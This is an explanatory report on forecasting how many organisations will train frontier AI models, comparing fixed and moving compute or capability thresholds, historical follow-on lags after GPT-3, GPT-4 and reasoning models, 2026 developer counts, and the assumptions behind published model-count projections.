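# Forecasting how many developers will reach frontier AI capability

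## What counts as a developer at the AI frontier?

A frontier developer is an organisation that has itself trained an artificial intelligence model at or near the best level of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind fit almost any version of that definition. Beyond these leaders, the list of organisations depends on how "near" is measured and how far behind the best a model can be. Anyone forecasting the number of frontier developers in five years has to settle both first. Forecasters have mostly avoided this by counting models instead of the organisations behind them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a projection from a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, leaves the number of developers to future work.

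### Training compute

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, computers run the model over text cut into short fragments, called tokens, and adjust the parameters so that its predictions improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. For language models the usual estimate is

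training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where about two operations per parameter and token go into making a prediction and about four into correcting it. As an illustration with invented inputs, a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The levels that come up most often in law are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and the invented model falls short of both. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

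Compute matters mainly as a rough stand-in for capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists its practical advantages: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and whoever operates the computing facility may be able to verify it. The same report advises against using compute alone.

Compute appears to account for more of a model's performance at the frontier than across the field as a whole. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, vary with compute, release date and developer. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a model from 50% to about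 69%. Differences in compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, but the paper attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The frontier estimate is based on only two models, the best from the earliest period (Meta's Llama 2 70B, where compute's share was 77%) and the best from the latest (OpenAI's GPT-4.5, where it was 88%).

Among developers below the top, skill matters a great deal. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much, with the largest advantages among smaller models. An efficient organisation can therefore do better than its compute suggests. Compute is a decent guide to which two or three organisations lead, but a much weaker guide to whether the tenth belongs on the list.

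### Whom to count

Counting models is different from counting developers. Epoch AI counts models that involve a new training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one entry because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Even with variants merged, ten entries might come from ten companies or from four. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for national rules and international institutions, says frontier training runs happen once or twice a year, among a few capable companies.

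Using a model is also different from training one. Anyone may download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A firm that adapts one to legal work, or rents access to a competitor's model, may sell an excellent product, but it is not a frontier developer because it depends on someone else for the expensive training. That boundary was easy to draw while adaptation cost little compared with the original training. It is harder now that companies improve the reasoning of finished models with large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites this change among its reasons for doubting that the model is a good unit for regulation at all. One consistent rule would count only the operations each organisation carried out itself. A company that improved a rival's open-weight model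 would then reach a 10^26 FLOP threshold only if it used that much compute on the improvement.

The number of organisations that have ever passed a given level can only rise, but the number active at the frontier can fall as companies merge, run out of money or stop training large models. Some forecasts instead count new arrivals. Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024), a question on a website where volunteers submit probability forecasts, concerns companies that become leading labs within two years of their founding. That number could be high even if the total number of developers at the frontier fell.

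An unreleased model counts under the definition above, since the test is whether the organisation trained it, but the available data mostly leave such models out. Epoch AI includes only publicly known models, which often become public some time after training ends, though it considers the largest models of any period likely to be public. The RAND Forecasting Initiative also uses a model's publication date in its question on whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027.

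Secrecy distorts a count of developers less than a count of models, because a company that withholds its newest model has usually released earlier ones and is already on the list. It can still cause errors in either direction. The count is too low if it misses a developer that has published nothing, such as a state programme. It can be too high if the definition requires developers to be within some distance of the record and the leader has secretly broken that record.

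### Definitions in use

The frontier can be defined by a fixed or a moving threshold. A fixed threshold stays the same over time, such as 10^26 FLOP of training compute or the capability of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A moving threshold depends on the current leader, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run.

Epoch AI uses that last threshold, counting a model as near the frontier if its training took more than 10% of the compute of the largest run. The rule applies to notable models, which meet at least one of the database's criteria: many citations, a high training cost, wide use, a record result or historical importance. The rule can be extended to developers by counting any organisation with at least one model of its own that passes.

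Under a looser definition that has circulated among people who write forecasting questions, an organisation is a "leading lab" if, within the last two years, it has performed a training run at least 1% as large as the largest ever at the time.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6 times a year. At that pace, a run at 10% of the record is about a year and a half behind the leader, and a run at 1% is three years behind. The two-year window loosens the leading-lab definition further, so that it includes organisations few people would place at the frontier. An organisation whose only large run took place two years ago, at 1% of the record then, would still be on the list today, though its model used about one two-thousandth of the current record's compute.

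The closest thing to a direct forecast of the developer count is *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?*, a Metaculus question by dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023). A companion question indicates that whether a lab counted as frontier depended on its training compute. According to the copy of that question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, titled *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, the frontier labs on 28 April 2023 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face were among the labs that would join them with roughly ten times more training compute. Neither group includes xAI, which passed 10^26 FLOP less than two years later.

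Other definitions use performance instead of compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent inspection of AI companies, defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. If compute alone determined performance, a year's lag would correspond to about 22% of the compute of the largest run at the growth rate above, so this definition would be stricter than the 10% rule. In practice, developers can often match last year's best model with less compute than it took to train, so an efficient developer may meet the performance definition without meeting the compute threshold.

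Definitions based on performance are closer to what most people mean by the frontier, but they have two problems. First, the list of developers depends on the test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, the efficiency gap between models near the top and near the bottom of the range, after allowing for developer and date, widened from 41-fold to 186-fold, which suggests that some developers had focused on mathematics. Second, a score doesn't show who trained the model. A firm that has lightly adapted a strong open-weight model will score about as well as the organisation that built it, so a count of developers by capability must also require that the organisation trained the model itself.

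### One list of developers, three counts

The figures below are invented, only to show how much the choice of definition matters. Six developers, A to F, each complete one large training run in Year 1. By Year 4, all except C have completed a larger run, all in the same year, and A's sets a new record. C has stopped training models and now builds products on another company's model.

| Developer | Largest run by Year 1 (FLOP) | Largest run by Year 4 (FLOP) |
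|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^28 |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^27 |
| C | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 (no new run) |
| D | 5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| E | 4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| F | 1 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

| Definition | Count in Year 1 | Count in Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Has ever trained a model above 10^26 FLOP | 3 (A, B, C) | 5 (A, B, C, D, E) |
| Over 10% of the largest run | 5 (A, B, C, D, E) | 2 (A, B) |
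| Within two orders of magnitude of the largest run, in the last two years | 6 (all) | 4 (A, B, D, E) |

The fixed count rises from three to five over the same years in which the 10% count falls from five to two. D and E each used at least five times more compute than before, which took them past the fixed threshold, but A used 33 times more, which raised the 10% threshold above their runs. If A had grown more slowly than the rest, the 10% count could have risen too. C, which exited, stays in the fixed count permanently. It drops out of the leading-lab count only because of the two-year window, since its old run is still above 1% of the new record.

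A forecast that "the number of frontier developers will grow" is incomplete without a definition of the capability level that counts as frontier, including whether that level changes over time.

### Who needs the number

Regulators need to know how many frontier developers to expect so they can decide how many staff they need. To define the frontier, the law has so far favoured fixed thresholds for training compute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limiting who may use powerful models, cites the two best-known ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP presents systemic risk, and the United States' Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds at 10^26.

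The EU threshold is in force, and the duties attached to it have applied since August 2025. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that the US Commerce Department issued that same month, also used 10^26 FLOP to decide which unpublished model parameters needed an export licence. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold. It covers developers that train models above 10^26 FLOP and applies its heavier duties only to those with annual revenue over $500 million.

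As the leading developers advance, a fixed compute threshold covers developers further behind the frontier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that such a threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that may lack the means to comply, and argues for regulating the company instead of the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is wary of generic thresholds based on company characteristics, because they might miss a small but influential developer (its example is DeepSeek) and cover a large firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* keeps the compute threshold but expects it to rise over time so that it affects only a small number of systems, which in effect makes it a moving threshold with occasional adjustments.

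The choice directly affects workload. The effort needed to test models is proportional to the number of models. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose cover a company's security, internal use of AI and decision-making as a whole, so the work they require depends on the number of companies.

Competition authorities have a different use for the count. Epoch AI wants a forecast because it would show how competitive AI development is likely to become. For that purpose, it helps little to know how many developers have ever passed an old capability level. The number of active developers close to the current leader in capability is more informative. A market with hundreds of AI products may still depend on models from three or four developers.

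People planning an agreement among developers, such as one to hold back a dangerous capability, need to know how many parties must sign. The joint-statement question on Manifold required at least three signatories that were frontier labs when they signed, so the definition of "frontier lab" alone could decide whether a statement qualified. A real agreement would probably need a fixed capability threshold, because a capability remains just as dangerous when the leading developer moves further ahead. It would also have to include developers that release nothing, since, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a model can do harm without being deployed outside the company that made it.

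## How many developers have reached the frontier, and how fast did others follow?

A model for forecasting the number of frontier developers should at least fit what has happened since 2020. That record is short and covers few developers. Only 12 have a test score that matches GPT-4's, for example. The basic quantity is the follow-on lag, the time between the first developer reaching a capability level and a later one reaching it. Each later developer has its own lag, and together the lags give the number of developers that have reached the level by any date.

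### The spread of GPT-3-like models

The first level with a detailed history is that of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI published in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) contains case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like", meaning that they generated text in the same way as GPT-3, used all their parameters for every token, and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's training compute. The other two were clearly weaker, and Cottier included them for other reasons. He also surveyed every candidate he could find up to September 2022 and counted 13 GPT-3-like models, though he looked less closely at those outside the case studies.

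The first model better than GPT-3 was Gopher, from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. Gopher finished training in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication. DeepMind published nothing about it until December 2021, so an outside observer would have measured a lag of 19 months. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by about four months, which would mean the two models were finished at least 11 months apart. DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models before GPT-3 became public, and Cottier considers its speed unusual.

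It took 23 months for anyone to give outside researchers a model as good as GPT-3. Meta built that model, OPT-175B, to replicate GPT-3 and published it in May 2022. Its accuracy was about 2% lower on average across 14 tests, just close enough for Rethink Priorities to count it as equal. Cottier later said that if he were starting again, he probably would not class it as a successful replication. Researchers had to apply to Meta for access, and he estimated that hundreds to thousands of them could get it.

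Most developers caught up through incremental research, making fairly small changes to known methods to train a comparable or better model of their own. The study identified nine such models before OPT-175B, none with widely accessible parameters. Replication, or training a copy of the same design from scratch, was rarer. Besides OPT-175B, the only explicit attempt was by EleutherAI, an independent research group, which produced a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size. From May 2022, open publication became the main way to obtain a GPT-3-like model, which increases the number of users but not the number of frontier developers.

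Independent discovery seems to have mattered little. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not shared its results, it would have taken another six months (90% range of 1 to 18 months) for anyone else to discover either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it.

These lags depend heavily on when organisations decided to start. Meta's lag was 23 months, but it needed only about 78 days to go from starting the OPT-175B project to having a trained model. Google already had the staff, data and computers, but it was slower than DeepMind to see how much language models would gain from being larger, and took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Less wealthy organisations mainly lacked access to compute, and secondarily engineers who had trained models of that size. Rethink Priorities is 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company with machine learning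 research and over $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one. Extrapolating the lags of the rich followers to everyone else will therefore predict too many developers.

The 13 models came from 11 developers, counting each joint project as one. They were OpenAI, Google, Meta, and Microsoft with Nvidia in the United States; DeepMind in Britain; Naver in South Korea; AI21 Labs in Israel; Inspur, Baidu, and Tsinghua University with the start-up Zhipu in China; and BigScience, an international collaboration that Hugging Face and two French research agencies started. Naver may not belong on this list, because Cottier was only 50% confident that its model matched GPT-3.

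He also made a rare forecast of the number of developers rather than models. He expected about 20 more developers to train GPT-3-like models by August 2024, partly because training had become cheaper. Epoch AI's list of tested models includes at least seven newcomers by that date: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral, MosaicML, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The real number is certainly higher because the list leaves out untested models, so the forecast may not have been far off.

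### GPT-4 and the first reasoning models

For later levels, test scores can replace the case studies. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number, on a scale where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI's original GPT-4 scores 126, its o1-preview 136, and the finished o1 143. o1-preview was the first reasoning model, which is a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

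For each score, the table ranks developers by the release date of their first tested model that matched it. The GPT-3 row instead uses Cottier's definition and dates. Figures in brackets are follow-on lags in months.

| Level | First | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-like (10^23 FLOP) | OpenAI, May 2020 | DeepMind, December 2020 (7) | Google, by September 2021 (16) | BigScience, July 2022 (26) |
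| GPT-4 (score 126) | OpenAI, March 2023 | Anthropic, March 2024 (12) | Mistral, July 2024 (16) | Moonshot, July 2025 (28) |
| o1-preview (score 136) | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 (4) | xAI, April 2025 (7) | Meta, April 2026 (19) |
| o1 (score 143) | OpenAI, December 2024 | Google DeepMind, March 2025 (3) | Alibaba, July 2025 (7) | Meta, April 2026 (16) |
| GPT-5 (score 150) | OpenAI, August 2025 | Google DeepMind, November 2025 (3) | Meta, April 2026 (8) | |

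The last cell is blank because the scores, which run to May 2026, show only seven developers at GPT-5's level.

The dates for the tenth developer are the latest plausible ones, because many models have no score, including Amazon's Nova Pro and GLM-4.5 from Zhipu (now Z.ai). Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, counts as the tenth developer to reach GPT-4's level with Kimi K2, whose score comes from an earlier edition of Epoch AI's index. Z.ai probably reached that level before Moonshot. Epoch AI inferred from test results that an older Z.ai model, GLM-4-Plus, took more compute than GPT-4.

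The earlier ranks are less sensitive to missing scores, but they depend on which version of a model someone tested. Google DeepMind announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, two weeks before Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. The version with a score dates from May, so Google DeepMind comes third at GPT-4's level instead of second. Similarly, xAI announced Grok 3 in February 2025, but the tested version appeared in April.

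The choice of reference score does not greatly affect the dates. GPT-4's score is uncertain, ranging from about 122 to 134, and the June 2023 version scored 122, four points below the original. If the threshold were 122, Anthropic would still be second in March 2024, and the fifth developer would reach it in May 2024 instead of July. In the GPT-3 row, Google's early model meets the compute definition but probably performed worse than GPT-3. If the row required equal performance, the fifth date would move to October 2021 and the tenth would stay the same.

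The second developer took a year to match GPT-4 but four months to match o1-preview. One reason is that the quick followers already had most of what they needed to build a reasoning model. Epoch AI's estimates of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.5 × 10^24 for R1, the reasoning model built on it, imply that the extra training added only about 6% to the compute. Like Google in 2020, the followers lacked evidence that a new approach would work. Once OpenAI provided it, organisations with a strong base model could copy the idea within months.

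The number of developers that had reached each level nine months after the first has grown. Including OpenAI, it was two for GPT-3, one for GPT-4, six for o1-preview, five for o1 and seven for GPT-5. Some of that increase comes from differences in how far each model was ahead of earlier ones. GPT-4 was about eight points above a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released later the same year, while GPT-5 was less than three points above xAI's Grok 4, which had come out a month before. Competitors needed a smaller improvement to pass GPT-5, so its short lags don't prove that followers have become faster at closing a gap of a given size.

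The lags for later ranks haven't shrunk as much. The tenth developer reached o1-preview's level after 19 months, compared with 26 for GPT-3 and 28 for GPT-4. A forecasting model fitted only to second-place lags would show developers catching up roughly three times as fast as they did for GPT-4. A model fitted to tenth-place lags would show a much smaller speedup, and missing scores may account for part of that speedup.

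### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most widely reported lags concern open-weight models. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and seven points.

Lags on narrower tests tend to be longer. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (August 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives a lag of six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about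 seven months in September on a test of visual and spatial reasoning using photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

Each of these figures measures how long ago a closed model first did as well as the best open one does now. Even when that lag is short, the best open model can be well behind the current leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On 17 June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

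None of this shows how many developers are following. If n followers reach a level with lags L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ, the published figure corresponds to the smallest:

best follower's lag = min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

The same published lag for the fastest follower is compatible with many developers reaching the frontier or only a few. Suppose ten followers all match the leader four months after its release. The fastest follower's lag is four months, and 11 developers have reached the leader's level after a year. If one follower instead takes four months and the other nine take 40 months, the lag is still four months, but only two developers have reached that level after a year.

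Very few developers are needed to produce a short lag, as the open-weight figures for early 2026 show. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and then its Kimi K2.6, had the highest score of any open model in Epoch AI's index for most of the time between late January and May. If every other open-weight developer had stopped work in January, the average lag would have been nearly the same. By August, at least two open-weight developers had strong models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged both GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that had driven Anthropic's revenue.

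Open-weight models are also an imperfect sample of followers, so counting developers requires listing them individually. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, so a leader can shorten the lag without any new developer catching up. The lag also excludes Meta's Muse Spark and xAI's Grok 4.20, which are available only as services, even though both outscored every tested open-weight model in spring 2026.

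### The count in 2026

The table below applies two thresholds on the same index, one fixed and one moving. The fixed threshold is GPT-4's score of 126, and a developer that has ever matched it stays on the list. The moving threshold requires a developer to be no more than a year behind the best model, as in the definition that Brundage and colleagues proposed for audits. At the end of May 2026, that meant scoring at least 147, the score of OpenAI's o3, which was the best model a year earlier.

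| Country | Has matched GPT-4 | Within a year of the leader, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| China | Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai | Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai |
| France | Mistral | |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

Both totals are minimums because they exclude developers without a score. By late 2026, the fixed total may have risen but cannot have fallen. The moving total may have changed in either direction, although Z.ai and Moonshot seem to have kept their places, judging by GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

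A count of eight to ten developers on the moving list is fairer than nine. MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, passed by less than a fifth of a point, and DeepSeek missed by less than one point. Both margins are far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. DeepSeek had also released a newer model, V4-Pro, that had no score yet. A stricter rule lowers the count much more. Only five developers, all American, had matched the best model of six months earlier.

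Applying both thresholds at the end of May in earlier years gives a short time series:

| End of May | Has matched GPT-4 | Within a year of the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 | 3 |
| 2025 | 9 | 9 |
| 2026 | 12 | 9 |

The moving count tripled from three to nine in one year and was still nine at the next observation. By then, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Mistral had dropped out, and MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai had replaced them. Three observations are too few to establish a trend, but a model that can only add developers could not reproduce these departures.

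A fixed compute threshold gives a different list. Epoch AI identified 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Its *Data on AI Models* dates the count of more than 30 such models to June 2025. The 33 models came from 12 developers. Seven are American: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai are Chinese, Mistral is French and Aramco is Saudi. Including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, would bring the total to 13 developers, but Epoch AI calls its estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for that model speculative.

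Only eight of those 13 developers are also among the 12 that have matched GPT-4's score. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have matched it, but Epoch AI does not put any of their models above 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's V4-Pro falls just short, at an estimated 9.7 × 10^24. A regulator that relied only on the compute threshold could therefore miss developers close to the frontier while tracking Aramco and Inflection.

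Several places on the compute list also depend on rough estimates. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of the true 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the list's threshold. Another 22 models might belong on the list. A moving threshold based on compute would be even less reliable, because the record for training compute is itself uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in that list and is about six times as high in its newer data.

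### Developers that fell behind

Inflection is the clearest case of a developer that left the frontier. It trained Inflection-2 with about 10^25 FLOP in 2023, when very few organisations could, and then lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024.

Other developers kept training models but fell further behind, measured by how long before each release another developer had first reached the same score in Epoch AI's index. Mistral was about three months behind with Mistral Large 2 in July 2024 and eight months behind with Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. DeepSeek was about one month behind with R1 in January 2025 and more than seven months behind with V3.2 in December 2025. Microsoft, by contrast, matched GPT-4 in December 2024 with a small model, Phi-4, that used less than a twentieth of the training compute. It then fell off the moving list because the threshold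 rose and no later Microsoft model had a score above it.

A developer that falls behind the frontier can recover. Meta was one month behind when it released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, and seven months behind with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. A year later, Muse Spark narrowed the gap to about two months. A forecasting model that assumes developers never return to the frontier after leaving it would have stopped counting Meta just before it returned.

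Turnover is even greater over a longer period. Of the 11 developers that had trained GPT-3-like models by September 2022, six were absent from the moving list in May 2026: AI21 Labs, Baidu, BigScience, Inspur, Naver, and Microsoft with Nvidia. The other five developers account for four of the list's nine names, because DeepMind and Google merged their laboratories in 2023. The remaining five names are Alibaba, Anthropic, MiniMax, Moonshot and xAI, none of which had a model on the 2022 list.

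## What do forecasts of model numbers imply about developers?

Neither of the two detailed forecasts of the AI frontier gives a number of developers. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning projected how many models would exceed certain levels of training compute by the end of 2028. Epoch AI published its own projection, to 2030, the following month. Earlier, in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) had listed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP. They thought it would be useful to know how many organisations could build such models, but left that question outside their project.

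Both forecasts still constrain the number of developers, because each relies on an assumption about how a year's training compute is divided among runs of different sizes. If the largest run uses half of that compute, at most one other developer can match the leader that year, but up to 19 others could if it uses a twentieth.

### Dividing a compute budget

Kumar and Manning start with the world's yearly AI compute, which grows by a factor of 4.1 each year in their median projection. They then narrow this to the share used to train models for release, leaving out compute for other work, such as experiments and running finished models for customers.

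They then multiply the training compute by the largest-model share to get the size of the largest run. The largest-model share is the fraction of a year's training compute for released models that went into the largest one. This share is uncertain, so they let it range from 0.05 to 0.50.

The last step spreads the compute over models of different sizes:

fraction of compute in models no larger than m = (m / M)^k

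Here M is the size of the largest run. The exponent k, which ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, is called the allocation gradient because the rule is a straight line with slope k on a graph with two logarithmic axes.

Their example for 2023 starts with 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute. If k is 1, models smaller than a tenth of the largest run account for a tenth of the total. The top order of magnitude gets the other 90%, or 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP. Continuing the rule downwards gives the remaining rows:

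| Size relative to the largest run | Share of compute | Compute in 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | 90% | 1.22 × 10^26 |
| 1% to 10% | 9% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9% | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Below 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4 × 10^23 |

The number of models in each row is the row's compute divided by the size of a typical run. Across the first three rows, both compute and run size fall by a factor of ten from one row to the next, so all three rows contain about the same number of models. The models are spread evenly across the orders of magnitude even though almost all the compute is near the frontier.

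### Why one count climbs and the other stays level

If k is 1 and run sizes vary continuously, the method reduces to a short formula. With s as the largest-model share,

number of models larger than m in a year ≈ ln(M / m) / s

where ln is the natural logarithm. For models within one order of magnitude of the largest run, M / m is 10 and the formula gives 2.3 / s. The year's total compute has dropped out. A larger budget makes every run bigger, including the largest, so the number of runs within a factor of ten of the largest stays the same.

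The table below applies this formula from 2023 to 2028. This simplified calculation assumes that compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year and that training takes a constant share of it. The largest-model share is fixed at 0.16, the geometric mean of the range's endpoints, 0.05 and 0.50.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | Within one order of magnitude of the largest |
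|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| 2024 | 8.9 × 10^25 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 2025 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 22 | 8 | 14 |
| 2026 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 31 | 17 | 14 |
| 2027 | 6.1 × 10^27 | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 49 | 35 | 14 |

Over the whole period, this comes to about 160 models above 10^25 FLOP and 85 above 10^26, close to the published medians of 165 and 81. Kumar and Manning also forecast 14 to 16 models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest run, close to the 14 in the last column. The formula therefore seems to capture most of what drives their results.

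It also explains why the growth is, as the paper describes it, faster than linear but slower than exponential. The ratio of the largest run to a fixed threshold grows by a factor of 4.1 each year. Each year therefore adds about nine more new models than the year before, since ln(4.1) / 0.16 is 8.8. Because this yearly increase is constant, the running total grows roughly with the square of time.

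Past model counts show the same contrast between a fixed threshold and the frontier. Rahman and colleagues found 21 new models above 10^23 FLOP in 2022 and 42 in 2023, while only a few models were at the frontier at any time. However, the count in the last column stays level because Kumar and Manning assume the same range for the largest-model share every year, so their method cannot show whether the frontier is becoming more or less crowded.

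The largest-model share also accounts for much of the uncertainty in the fixed counts. Lowering it from 0.50 to 0.05 in the formula raises the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 from about 38 to about 180. The published 90% interval, which also allows for uncertainty in the other inputs, is 45 to 148. The allocation gradient matters much less near the frontier, where raising it from 0.9 to 1.1 changes the number of models in the top order of magnitude by about 3%.

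The growth rate of compute is a weaker part of the forecast. Kumar and Manning took one of their growth rates, 3.4 times a year, from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress. In Dean's forecast, that rate is for the leading company's compute. The world's stock of AI compute grows only 2.25 times a year, and the leading company's share of it grows 1.5 times a year, which multiply to about 3.4. Using 3.4 for the whole world counts one company's growing share as growth in total compute.

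The assumed growth rate of training compute strongly affects forecasts for fixed thresholds. If training compute grew by a factor of 2.25 a year, the formula would give about 33 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 instead of 85. The number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest run would still be 14.

### Drawing models from a historical distribution

Epoch AI takes the number of models as an input instead of deriving it from a compute budget. It first projects the size of the largest training run from the cost of the computing cluster, the computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. With values near the middle of its starting ranges, a $3 billion cluster at $36,000 per chip contains about 83,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 100 days, the run uses 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26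 for Grok-3.

The other three inputs are the number of notable models released each year, the number that use more than 10% of the compute of the largest run, and the historical distribution of training compute. For the distribution, Epoch AI fitted a growth trend to the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024 and measured how far each model was above or below it. It then rescaled the results so that the largest run equals 1, which gives a histogram with many small runs and a few near 1.

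Next, Epoch AI reshapes the histogram to match its assumption about how many models are near the largest run. In the median scenario for 2030, 11 of the 162 notable models are above the 10% line, so the method moves models between size classes until about 7% of the distribution is above that line. This doesn't change the total number of models or the size of the largest run. The method then draws 162 values at random from the reshaped distribution, multiplies each by the projected size of the largest run, and counts how many exceed a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI repeats the process with different values of the uncertain inputs to produce 80% confidence intervals.

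Three of the inputs vary between scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above 10% of the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario continues past trends, in which the number of notable models grew 18% a year and the number near the largest training run grew 11%. Epoch AI calls the second trend weak. Its conservative scenario uses the historical median of three models near the largest run, while its aggressive scenario assumes that 18% of all notable models will be that close, which gives 56. Nobody has a good basis for choosing between 3 and 56, and this input matters most for the number of frontier developers.

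The power needed for training gives some reason to doubt the aggressive scenario. Epoch AI estimated that training every model in the median scenario would require around 50 gigawatts in 2030, about half the power it expected all AI data centres to have. The aggressive scenario would require 700 gigawatts, nearly all of it for training, which is roughly the highest published projection for all AI use. Epoch AI considers this possible but unlikely, even after halving the cost of the largest cluster from about $2 trillion to about $1 trillion.

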